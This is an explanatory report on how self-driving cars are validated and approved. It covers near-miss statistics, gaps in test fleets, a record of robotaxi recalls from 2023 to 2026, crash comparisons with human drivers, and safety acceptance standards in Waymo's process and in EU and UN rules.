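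Suppose a car has 100 near misses with less than one second to collision in 100,000 kilometres, and *σ* is 0.1 seconds.

| *ξ* | Near misses with under 0.8 seconds left | Predicted distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11 | No crash ever |
| 0 | 14 | 22 million km |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 million km |

With 100 near misses, the typical error in *ξ* is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between these three cases. Their predictions range from one crash per million kilometres to none.

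The method has nevertheless worked in some tests. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied it to recordings of ordinary driving and got results consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than a conventional test needs. The accuracy depended heavily on how they measured closeness. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), a model based on data from Waymo's sensors predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Errors in predicting the most severe near misses are worrying because these events are closest to the crashes that engineers want to predict. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a 2026 extension that covers whole road corridors and adds near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure.

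Extrapolating from near misses to crashes fails when a car's crashes are not simply more extreme versions of its near misses. A car that usually brakes slightly late has many near misses from which engineers can extrapolate. But if a car's software doesn't detect a pedestrian, it can't calculate a time to collision, so the car records no near miss even if it passes within centimetres. To count these near misses, engineers need another source, such as a roadside camera or labels that people add afterwards.

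### What a test fleet does not encounter

Betschinske and colleagues stress that test driving must include the relevant conditions as often as they occur in real use. This is easy to get wrong. The lidar data of Adee and colleagues contained 199,645 data points from highways and only 863 from city streets, so the experts could not establish whether city driving affected the number of misses.

Robotaxi passengers may want to go to a hospital entrance or a street full of bars at closing time, but a test route planned for efficient data collection may include few such places. Silent running in private cars covers more places, but their drivers seldom stop in traffic to pick up passengers. Old recordings don't always fill these gaps. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers can replay them to test new software, but changing a sensor or its position on the car can require new test driving.

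Some events affect a whole city at once, such as a flood or a power cut that switches off the traffic lights. If such an event happens in a city once every ten years on average, a one-year test there has a 90% chance of missing it, whether the developer tests ten cars or a thousand. Testing in ten cities for a year would give a 63% chance of at least one such event, provided that the cities are affected independently. A Good-Turing estimate doesn't solve this problem, because if the event doesn't happen in a city that year, none of the cars there can encounter it.

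Even if the event occurs, a few test cars cannot show what happens when hundreds of driverless cars stop in the same streets. Silent running shows even less, because nobody on the road has to drive around a virtual car.

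## Failures found only after release, 2023 to 2026

Some failures were found only after robotaxis began carrying passengers without a driver. In the United States, many of these failures appear in public recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA and describe the remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually a software update that requires no workshop visit. The company often files the report after the update. For example, Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) in May 2025. The report covers 1,212 vehicles and concerns software older than a November 2024 release.

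| What the cars did | First known event | Recall | Vehicles | State of the repair at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: drove on with a person underneath | October 2023 | November 2023 | 950 | No driverless fleet left to test it |
| Waymo: passed stopped school buses | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3,067 | NHTSA is investigating incidents after the update |
| Waymo: drove on into flood water on faster roads | April 2026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
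| Waymo: entered freeway construction zones | April 2026 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Similar incidents from October onwards |
| Waymo: moved off after losing sight of a police officer | May 2026 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Update finished in early November |
| Waymo: entered closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; software remedy unfinished |

What the developer knew before a failure shows which part of its work needs improving. If nobody had listed the situation, the developer needs better ways of finding new ones. If the situation was listed but nobody knew that the car fails in it, the developer needs better tests. If the developer already knew about the failure but the repair failed, a better search for unknown hazards would not have helped.

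### Situations that nobody may have listed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such a collision, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

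Cruise changed its software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles. By then, its cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. If Cruise's estimate is right, the chance of having such a collision in five million miles is 5% to 39%. But a fleet driving two million miles a week, NHTSA's figure for Waymo in October 2025, would have one every five weeks to one year, on average.

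The Cruise crash is the best candidate for a situation that nobody had listed, though each part of it was foreseeable, since drivers knock pedestrians down and people end up under cars. If Cruise's engineers had listed a person trapped under the car, the failure was in testing, which didn't reveal that the collision detector could misjudge the impact. What happened afterward also gives little evidence about the repair. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

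The May 2026 crash, in which passing traffic hid a police officer from a Waymo car, also belongs here if Waymo's engineers had listed hand signals as a risk but not an officer who disappears from view. Waymo began sending out the corrected software in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. There has been little time since then to see whether the repair works.

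### Known situations with undiscovered failures

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), written by Waymo, describes how a software update made some Waymo cars set off again too early. Waymo's engineers had thought of school buses, and the software already included a feature that kept cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In a version released on 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way while the stop sign was still out.

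Waymo deployed this version widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation every 1.2 million miles. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, but with older versions in which, according to Waymo, the fault did not appear, so those miles did not reveal it.

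Replaying old recordings with the new software might have revealed the problem before release. The car only had to stay still until the bus had finished, so engineers could have counted any replay in which the software moved off earlier as a failure, without simulating how other road users would have reacted.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case, and its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its investigation that month after a media report about a Waymo car that came out of a side street and passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, film vehicles that fail to stop. The school district there had documented 19 incidents by the time Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about them.

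On 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets during a power cut across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and by Waymo's account they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, a failure that could not have appeared with only one car.

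Invented numbers show how this can happen. Twenty assistants who each need half a minute per question can answer 40 questions a minute. If 800 cars each ask one question every five minutes, 160 questions arrive per minute, and soon most of the cars are waiting. A developer could test one car at a dark intersection a thousand times, see it pass every time, and still miss this problem. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. Only another large power cut will show whether that is enough. Crowds can also cause trouble across a fleet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

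The software could also recognise flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Quartz (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it, and the designers may have weighed that danger against the danger of driving into water. If so, perception worked and the mistake was in the planning, so more tests of whether the car can detect water would not have revealed it.

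Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain, with map changes and new weather rules that kept cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. This was quick because Waymo didn't have to write and test new driving software, but it works only if the company can predict where the water will be. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions had not kept every car out of the water, but they applied only to faster roads, and some of the streets in May may have been slower ones.

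### Repairs that did not hold

Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Before the launch, its staff had publicly said that construction and police activity are different on freeways. Within a year, Waymo had problems with both.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

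The 13 events happened on only three days. On the last day, seven cars running the same driving software made the same kind of mistake. To estimate how often the fleet meets such a zone, an engineer should probably count closer to three encounters than 13, just as ten cars driving into the same flood would count as one encounter.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again and wrote new software. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also had remote assistants help more if a car still entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and extended freeway service to Austin in September.

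The next filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling police roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder, as Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That day, Waymo introduced limits meant to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports from the filing that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later.

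California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the ban covers both driverless testing and passenger service, and lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It told CBS News that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which returns the freeway software to supervised road driving.

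Waymo had tried three remedies by mid-November, and new incidents had followed each one. They resumed within a few weeks of the operational measures in April. After the June software, the first incident in the next filing came more than three months later, long enough for the software to seem successful. After the limits of 6 November, a new incident came in three days. Staying off freeways will certainly work, but Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* confirms that the company was still working on another remedy.

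The June repair was supposed to protect construction workers, but those on Route 101 faced the same danger in November as workers had in May. The autumn incidents may have had new causes in the software. A rolling roadblock differs from a construction zone, and a car may fail to recognise a closed lane for reasons unrelated to those Waymo found in May.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated every car affected by the fault that let its cars drive past stopped school buses. The company said the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update.

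That majority could have arisen even if the cars were passing buses less often than before, because the faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, NHTSA had almost a year of later reports, and the fleet had grown. Some early cases may also have involved cars still waiting for the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin school district's complaint about five violations after 5 November, the date of a letter from Waymo reassuring it about the software. The rollout had only begun that day. Even so, a complete repair would have left few later incidents to report.

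The recall did not address the cause of one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update had corrected how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, but it could not prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer.

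The car needed a person's answer only because its software was uncertain about a bus with flashing red lights and two stop arms, in clear weather and daylight. Engineers could treat the incident as a perception problem, a staff training problem or a mistake in deciding which questions to leave to a person. The public record does not show which of these explains most of the incidents after the update, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether one repair failed or several different failures led to similar incidents.

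### Cases that are hard to sort

How a failure is classified depends on how finely engineers describe the situation. Waymo's list before launch included "construction on a freeway" but may not have included "cones in the next lane while the car is avoiding another hazard." The events of May 2026 were an undiscovered failure in a listed situation if described broadly, or a situation nobody had listed if described narrowly. The broad description is fairer here because the danger comes from driving among workers at speed, and anyone who had listed construction zones knew about that danger.

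Less public evidence is available for other cases. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a failure involving smoke in July 2026. Smoke can block a camera's view and scatter a lidar's laser pulses, much as fog does, and every developer's list of hazards includes fog. Classifying the failure would require knowing whether Zoox had also tested its cars in smoke.

At least 100 robotaxis stopped in a single episode in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The stoppages probably had a common cause, which could have been a failed server, a lost phone connection or a faulty update. If it was a lost connection, any developer would have listed that risk for one car, but this one may have missed what happens when 100 cars on the same streets lose their connection.

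In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough given the school and the children nearby. The software may not have failed, since a careful human driver can also hit a child who runs into the road. If it did fail, there may have been no specific error to find, because the car could have followed all its rules and still driven faster than a careful person would have at that hour.

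### The crash record

The same fleet has a good record on crashes. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers cites alongside the two November recalls. About a year earlier, the company reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a 92% reduction.

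The company made these comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers it chooses. Even the average for people driving on the same streets includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a robotaxi company has to report its crashes to NHTSA. This difference in reporting makes the robotaxis look worse unless the analyst corrects for it, and the size of the correction is uncertain.

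Other analysts also find fewer crashes. A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found reductions of 65% and 68%, according to press reports. These are smaller than Waymo's figures but don't necessarily conflict with them, because the reduction may depend on which crashes the analyst counts. In Waymo's data, the reduction was larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general. The institute's figures are useful mainly because the insurers who fund it lose money if they underestimate crashes.

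The number of crashes can rise even as crashes per mile fall. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that the newspaper's analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate per million miles. For example, if the distance driven had quadrupled, three times as many accidents would mean a 25% lower rate.

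Waymo's record is still too short to support firm conclusions about deaths. At two million miles a week, its total would have grown from 100 million miles in July 2025 to about 240 million by the end of November 2026. The true figure is probably higher, since the number of trips has grown. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo is only now reaching totals of this size, and it drove those miles with many versions of the software, on a changing set of roads.

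### How a fleet can crash less and still fail like this

Crash statistics count only harm that has occurred, but most of the recalls were for dangerous behaviour that had not yet hurt anybody. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes. Those incidents therefore did not affect its crash rate, and the company could truthfully publish a better rate in the same months it filed the recalls.

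The incidents are also rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days up to 9 November. At the half a million trips a week that Waymo says it provides, that is about one incident per 260,000 trips, or 100 a year. If one such incident in 100 injured somebody, they would add one injury crash a year. If the fleet had 100 other injury crashes a year, and human drivers would have had 500 over the same distance, the extra crash would change the fleet's reduction in injury crashes from 80% to 79.8%, which is too small a difference to notice in the crash record.

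That average is of little use to the people working behind the cones, who face a danger that passengers and other drivers mostly do not. A car travelling at freeway speed could kill several of them at once. Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that the twelfth will be harmless, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a collision in as many as one entry in four.

The recalls don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, since nobody files recalls for human drivers. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five human drivers also passed the school bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how often each passes a stopped bus per thousand encounters, and they would need a similar count for construction zones. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided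 on its recall, but the filing does not give the numbers.

### Reading a list of recalls fairly

A recall list contains only the hazards that a developer missed or failed to repair before release. If one developer found 5,000 hazards before release and missed ten, and another found 50 and missed ten, their recall lists would look the same. The cases above therefore show that some serious failures got past analysis, simulation and supervised driving, but not what share of serious failures did.

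Ranking companies by their number of recalls would reward those that disclose less. Waymo has the most to disclose because it runs more driverless trips than any other American company, so its cars encounter rare situations first. It owns all the cars it recalled, and its monitoring can detect incidents that cause no injury and lead to no citation, as it did with the first school-bus case. A company with fewer cars or less careful monitoring would have a shorter list of recalls. Cruise told regulators too little about its worst crash and would have looked safer if the full recording had never come out.

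Even so, a company's own monitoring is not enough. Camera footage from buses, a journalist's report and a widely shared video of the car at the police roadblock brought incidents to public attention. Outsiders notice different things from a company, whose software saves the moments it was programmed to detect. A car that passes a bus without hard braking or a near miss may not trigger an alert.

Developers could make it easier to estimate the share of hazards they miss. With each recall, a company could publish whether the situation was on its hazard list at release, how it had tested the car in that situation and what the tests had shown. The hospital studies that compared hazard lists with reported incidents used this kind of information. For the November robotaxi recalls, outsiders would learn whether anyone at Waymo had listed a police officer hidden by traffic as a hazard, and what the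 tests of the June software had shown about lanes closed with cones.

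## How developers and regulators accept the risk that remains

A developer that waited until it had found every hazard would never release a car, so someone must eventually accept the remaining risk.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases a new version of its automated driving system. Waymo employees wrote the paper, so it is the company's description of its own process.

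| Criterion | Evidence that Waymo considers |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Analyses of hazards and their causes, and whether engineers have met the resulting requirements |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and how much harm could follow |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the car passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of a good driver |
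| 5. Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| 6. Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| 7. Traffic rules | Test scores, and how often the car follows or breaks particular rules |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Notable encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
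| 9. High severity | How the car performs in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how many of these may still be unknown |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug that driving or simulation has revealed |
| 11. Risk management | Missing or inadequate requirements, and the harm that could follow |
| 12. Field safety | New sources of risk in cars already in service |

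The fifth criterion comes closest to addressing whether the car is safer than a human driver. Waymo predicts a crash rate from crashes and near misses in its earlier driving, and simulates how some of those events could have ended differently. The prediction can include a hazard nobody has identified, but only if the hazard has already caused a crash or near miss.

The ninth criterion addresses unknown hazardous scenarios most directly. It includes an assessment of how well Waymo has reduced the number of unknown scenarios that could cause serious injury, based partly on how quickly new ones turn up. As with the Good-Turing estimate, a falling rate suggests that less remains to be found, but the rate can also fall because engineers keep searching the same streets with the same tools. Favarò and colleagues call this assessment qualitative and do not state what rate of discovery would be low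 enough.

Criteria 10 to 12 deal with surprises that have begun to appear. When engineers find a bug, they consider how new it is and how much harm it could do. Under the eleventh criterion, they compare what the car does with what it should do, which can reveal a missing requirement. If an issue's risk is still above "very low" after they have tried to reduce it, they must track the issue, and it needs its own review and approval. The twelfth criterion applies after release and allows Waymo to suspend all or part of its service.

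Three groups take part in the decision to release a new version. Each assessment method has an owner, who reports on the version and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The board also approves the targets before the results are known, so nobody can quietly lower them afterward. A separate team writes the safety case, to reduce the risk that people will defend their own work.

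The board can also attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operating domain, limiting the fleet's total mileage, dividing the mileage unevenly among cities, or sending the software to a few cars first. These limits reduce the harm from unidentified hazards, because a fleet that drives fewer miles encounters fewer of them.

The board has to use judgement to weigh Waymo's twelve results because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different sources of risk into one total. No criterion automatically outranks the others. A single poor result is seldom enough to block a whole release, although single events have done so.

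The paper gives no targets, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the process is. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum levels. Everyone who signs works for the company that wants to release the car. If Waymo used this process for its August 2025 software, the process let through a version that drove past stopped school buses, even though the seventh criterion covers traffic rules. Field monitoring then detected the first known case, which is the purpose of the twelfth criterion, but Waymo did not finish updating the cars until almost two months later.

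### Whether being safer than human drivers is enough

Positive risk balance, the acceptance criterion for BMW's Level 3 system, comes from an ethics commission set up by the German government. In 2017 the commission concluded that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission considered technically unavoidable risks acceptable if the cars met that condition.

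The best argument for this standard is that the total includes harm from every cause, and that keeping a safer car off the road means more people get hurt. Some supporters would accept a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report, which popularised the idea that developers should release cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

The public may want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a survey that Koopman and Widen cite, people seemed willing to tolerate cars that were four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept only cars that were a hundred times as safe.

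The comparison also depends on which human drivers the analyst chooses. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers cause 10 deaths on average roads and 4 on the safest roads, while a robotaxi that uses only the safest roads causes 5. The robotaxi would cause half as many deaths as people driving on average roads, but 25% more than people driving on the same roads it uses.

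Differences in equipment can also make crash comparisons misleading. Suppose that ordinary cars, many of them old, have 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 crashes with a person driving and 90 with the machine driver on. The machine driver's record is 10% better than average, but it makes the new cars more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis that estimated early users of one driver-supervised system had 11% more crashes with the automation on than off, after adjusting for driving conditions.

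Better data could fix these problems. Koopman and Widen's deeper objection is that even a correct total can hide an unfair shift of risk onto some groups. They imagine a car that halves road deaths but kills more pedestrians, and they say road workers might also face more danger.

They also argue that a good average safety record should not excuse careless driving. A court does not acquit someone who ran a red light while drunk just because that person had a clean record for the previous forty years. In their view, a company whose car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian should likewise be held responsible for that death, however many lives its other cars have saved.

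Counting only the crashes a car is blamed for can also distort its safety record. If robotaxis brake so unexpectedly that other drivers rear-end them twice as often as they do human-driven cars, the law may still blame the other driver every time. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers both in at-fault crashes and in all crashes.

One proposal sets six requirements. A car should pose less overall risk than comparable human driving, shift no risk onto vulnerable groups, and almost never drive negligently. Its developer should follow the industry's safety standards, remove unreasonable risk from each kind of behaviour, and address ethical questions such as who is responsible for a crash.

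A defender of positive risk balance could reply that these requirements might keep a life-saving car off the road. It is also hard to test whether a car meets them for every group. Suppose a car is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups of road users, and a statistician checks each group separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm. There is then a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to be worse off. For small groups, such as wheelchair users, the statistician is also likely to miss a real increase in danger, because there may be too few crashes to reveal it.

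A single recording of a car passing a stopped school bus can show engineers, without crash statistics, that the car drove dangerously and that others with the same software may do so too. Koopman and Widen's behavioural requirements are therefore more useful than the crash total for detecting a new hazard early. The total is still the best measure of whether the whole fleet does more good than harm. Before release, neither standard helps much with a hazard that no test has revealed.

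### Releasing on trust

Developers also face a circular problem. They are supposed to be confident that a car is safe enough before they allow large-scale driving, but only large-scale driving can give them that confidence. Koopman and Wagner suggest a way out that they call positive trust balance. The developer must have good reason to expect that the car is safe enough, but may release it while still uncertain if the developer commits to reducing the uncertainty afterwards.

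Koopman and Wagner's hypothetical developer has 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 billion simulated miles, and 10 million miles of road tests. Even if the road tests go perfectly, the developer knows only that the car is safe as far as anyone can tell. Koopman and Wagner would let the developer proceed if it meets four conditions.

Four practices can support a decision to accept the remaining risk. The first is to do as much analysis, simulation and testing as practicable. The second is engineering rigour, which includes following established standards for conventional software and avoiding known mistakes, such as training a neural network on its test data. The third is to learn from the cars in service by investigating near misses as well as crashes. The fourth is a safety culture in which, for example, nobody justifies a poor first version by promising that updates will fix it.

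Suppose such a developer is 90% sure that its cars have half the death rate of human drivers, but sees a 10% chance that they have three times the human rate. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.75 times the human rate, so the release looks worthwhile on average, even though there is a 10% chance that the fleet will be far more dangerous than the drivers it replaces.

In the bad case, the harm depends on how quickly the developer notices. At three times the human death rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would kill someone about every 15 weeks. Establishing that rate from deaths alone could take years. But if there are 1,000 near misses for every death, the dangerous fleet would have about 65 near misses a week and the safe one about 11. The developer could tell them apart within a week or two, probably before anyone died.

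Feedback from near misses works only if they rise and fall with deaths and the cars detect them. A self-driving car that drags a person trapped underneath may have had no earlier near misses of that kind. Field feedback is therefore weakest for some unforeseen failures.

The proposal also requires outsiders to trust the company. They can check how many miles it has tested, but its safety culture is much harder to judge, and the company has a reason to describe that culture favourably. Cruise showed that this trust can be misplaced when it failed to tell regulators openly about the woman its car had dragged. Koopman and Wagner ask for transparency, and a company could make its promise easier to check by stating publicly, before release, which results would make it take cars off the road.

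If hazards have a heavy tail, a developer could not afford to find enough of them before release to prove the car safe. A regulator that rejects Koopman and Wagner's approach, which relies on trusting the developer, would have to ban the cars or rely on evidence with the same gaps. Regulators could still reject a particular company, because some developers may not deserve that trust.

### Checking the safety case after release

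UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, sets out a more concrete way to learn from cars in service. The developer attaches safety performance indicators to the safety case. These measure whether its claims, such as that the car recognises closed lanes, still hold on the road. Koopman and Wagner distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which can reveal a problem earlier.

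Suppose a safety case claims that a car enters closed freeway lanes less than once per 10 million miles. The claim depends on cones or signs marking every closure and on the car recognising them in time. The developer could count every entry into a closed lane, whether or not anybody gets hurt. If the claim were true, the chance of two or more independent entries in the first million miles would be less than 0.5%, so two entries would be strong evidence that part of the argument is wrong.

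The developer can detect a false assumption even earlier by measuring the assumptions themselves. As indicators, it could count closures without cones or signs, such as rolling police roadblocks, and how often the car recognises cones later than the safety case assumes. Either indicator could show that the claim is unreliable before any car enters a closed lane. Engineers would also know which part of the argument to repair, which they could not learn from a rise in the crash rate.

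An indicator can check only a claim that somebody has written down. If the safety case leaves out closed lanes, no indicator will cover them. Broader measurements, such as tracking every traffic citation, complaint and stop that blocks a road, help fill this gap. The developer doesn't need to know the cause beforehand, though somebody still has to notice the event.

The developer also writes the claims. Koopman and Widen's paper on definitions of safety explains that UL 4600 leaves the acceptable level of risk for the car as a whole to be defined in the safety case. If the developer's claims are modest, the indicators will rarely contradict them. The indicators can show that a safety case is false, but someone other than the developer has to judge whether its claims are demanding enough.

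### What European law requires

Regulators have mostly left developers to set their own level of acceptable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which makes positive risk balance a legal requirement. But the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criteria from which it derives its tests.

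The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is one death per 250 million miles. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. By the rule of three, showing the indicative rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years for a fleet of 1,500 cars driving day and night.

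Under the EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer may register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit, but only for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to robotaxis, where it restricts how much harm an undiscovered flaw in one type can do.

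The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to the draft of the 2022 regulation because it let manufacturers define how safe their own vehicles had to be. The council wanted public authorities to decide, but they would have had little basis for doing so. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) observe in *Risk Management Core* that nobody has yet clearly defined what level of risk is unreasonable for self-driving vehicles. With driver assistance, the driver's abilities served as an implicit standard.

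European law requires the manufacturer to show that its vehicles do not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement addresses part of Koopman and Widen's objection, because good driving on motorways cannot make up for dangerous driving at crossings. The law also forbids the machine driver to put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside.

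The scenario requirement covers only scenarios that somebody has identified. The regulation contains a minimum list and requires manufacturers to add others for "reasonably foreseeable critical situations". Manufacturers can use expert analysis or recorded data, and should consider conditions more extreme than those in their databases. Unforeseeable situations fall outside this duty, but they come under the overall comparison with human driving and a further duty to monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant incidents and deal with any gaps that appear.

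The minimum tests include scenarios where an officer orders the vehicle to stop and where signs and cones mark roadworks. They would have covered the general kinds of situation behind several Waymo recalls. But a car could pass the test with the officer in full view and still fail to stop when a truck hides the officer. The approval authority may add scenarios, and it spot-checks the manufacturer's safety argument. Once the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk is legally acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

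### Rules elsewhere

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The automated driver must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes drunk drivers. The rules also exclude systems that keep learning and changing themselves while they drive. Pre-release evidence would be much less useful if the software could change without approval.

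The UN rules contain few fixed tests. According to a report of the forum's March session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail criteria. Under the proposal for one of the two sets of rules, the manufacturer has to test its system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and show that their simulations and other test environments are credible.

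This approach suits unknown scenarios better than a fixed list of tests would, because a manufacturer could tune its car to pass a list. It also makes the result depend heavily on the auditors. An auditor can check that a company has a method for finding new hazards and follows it, but cannot check whether its list of hazards is complete. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as the start of a framework that will need refinement and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. Countries may also have to act before the rules bind anyone. Canada, for example, must first put them into its own law.

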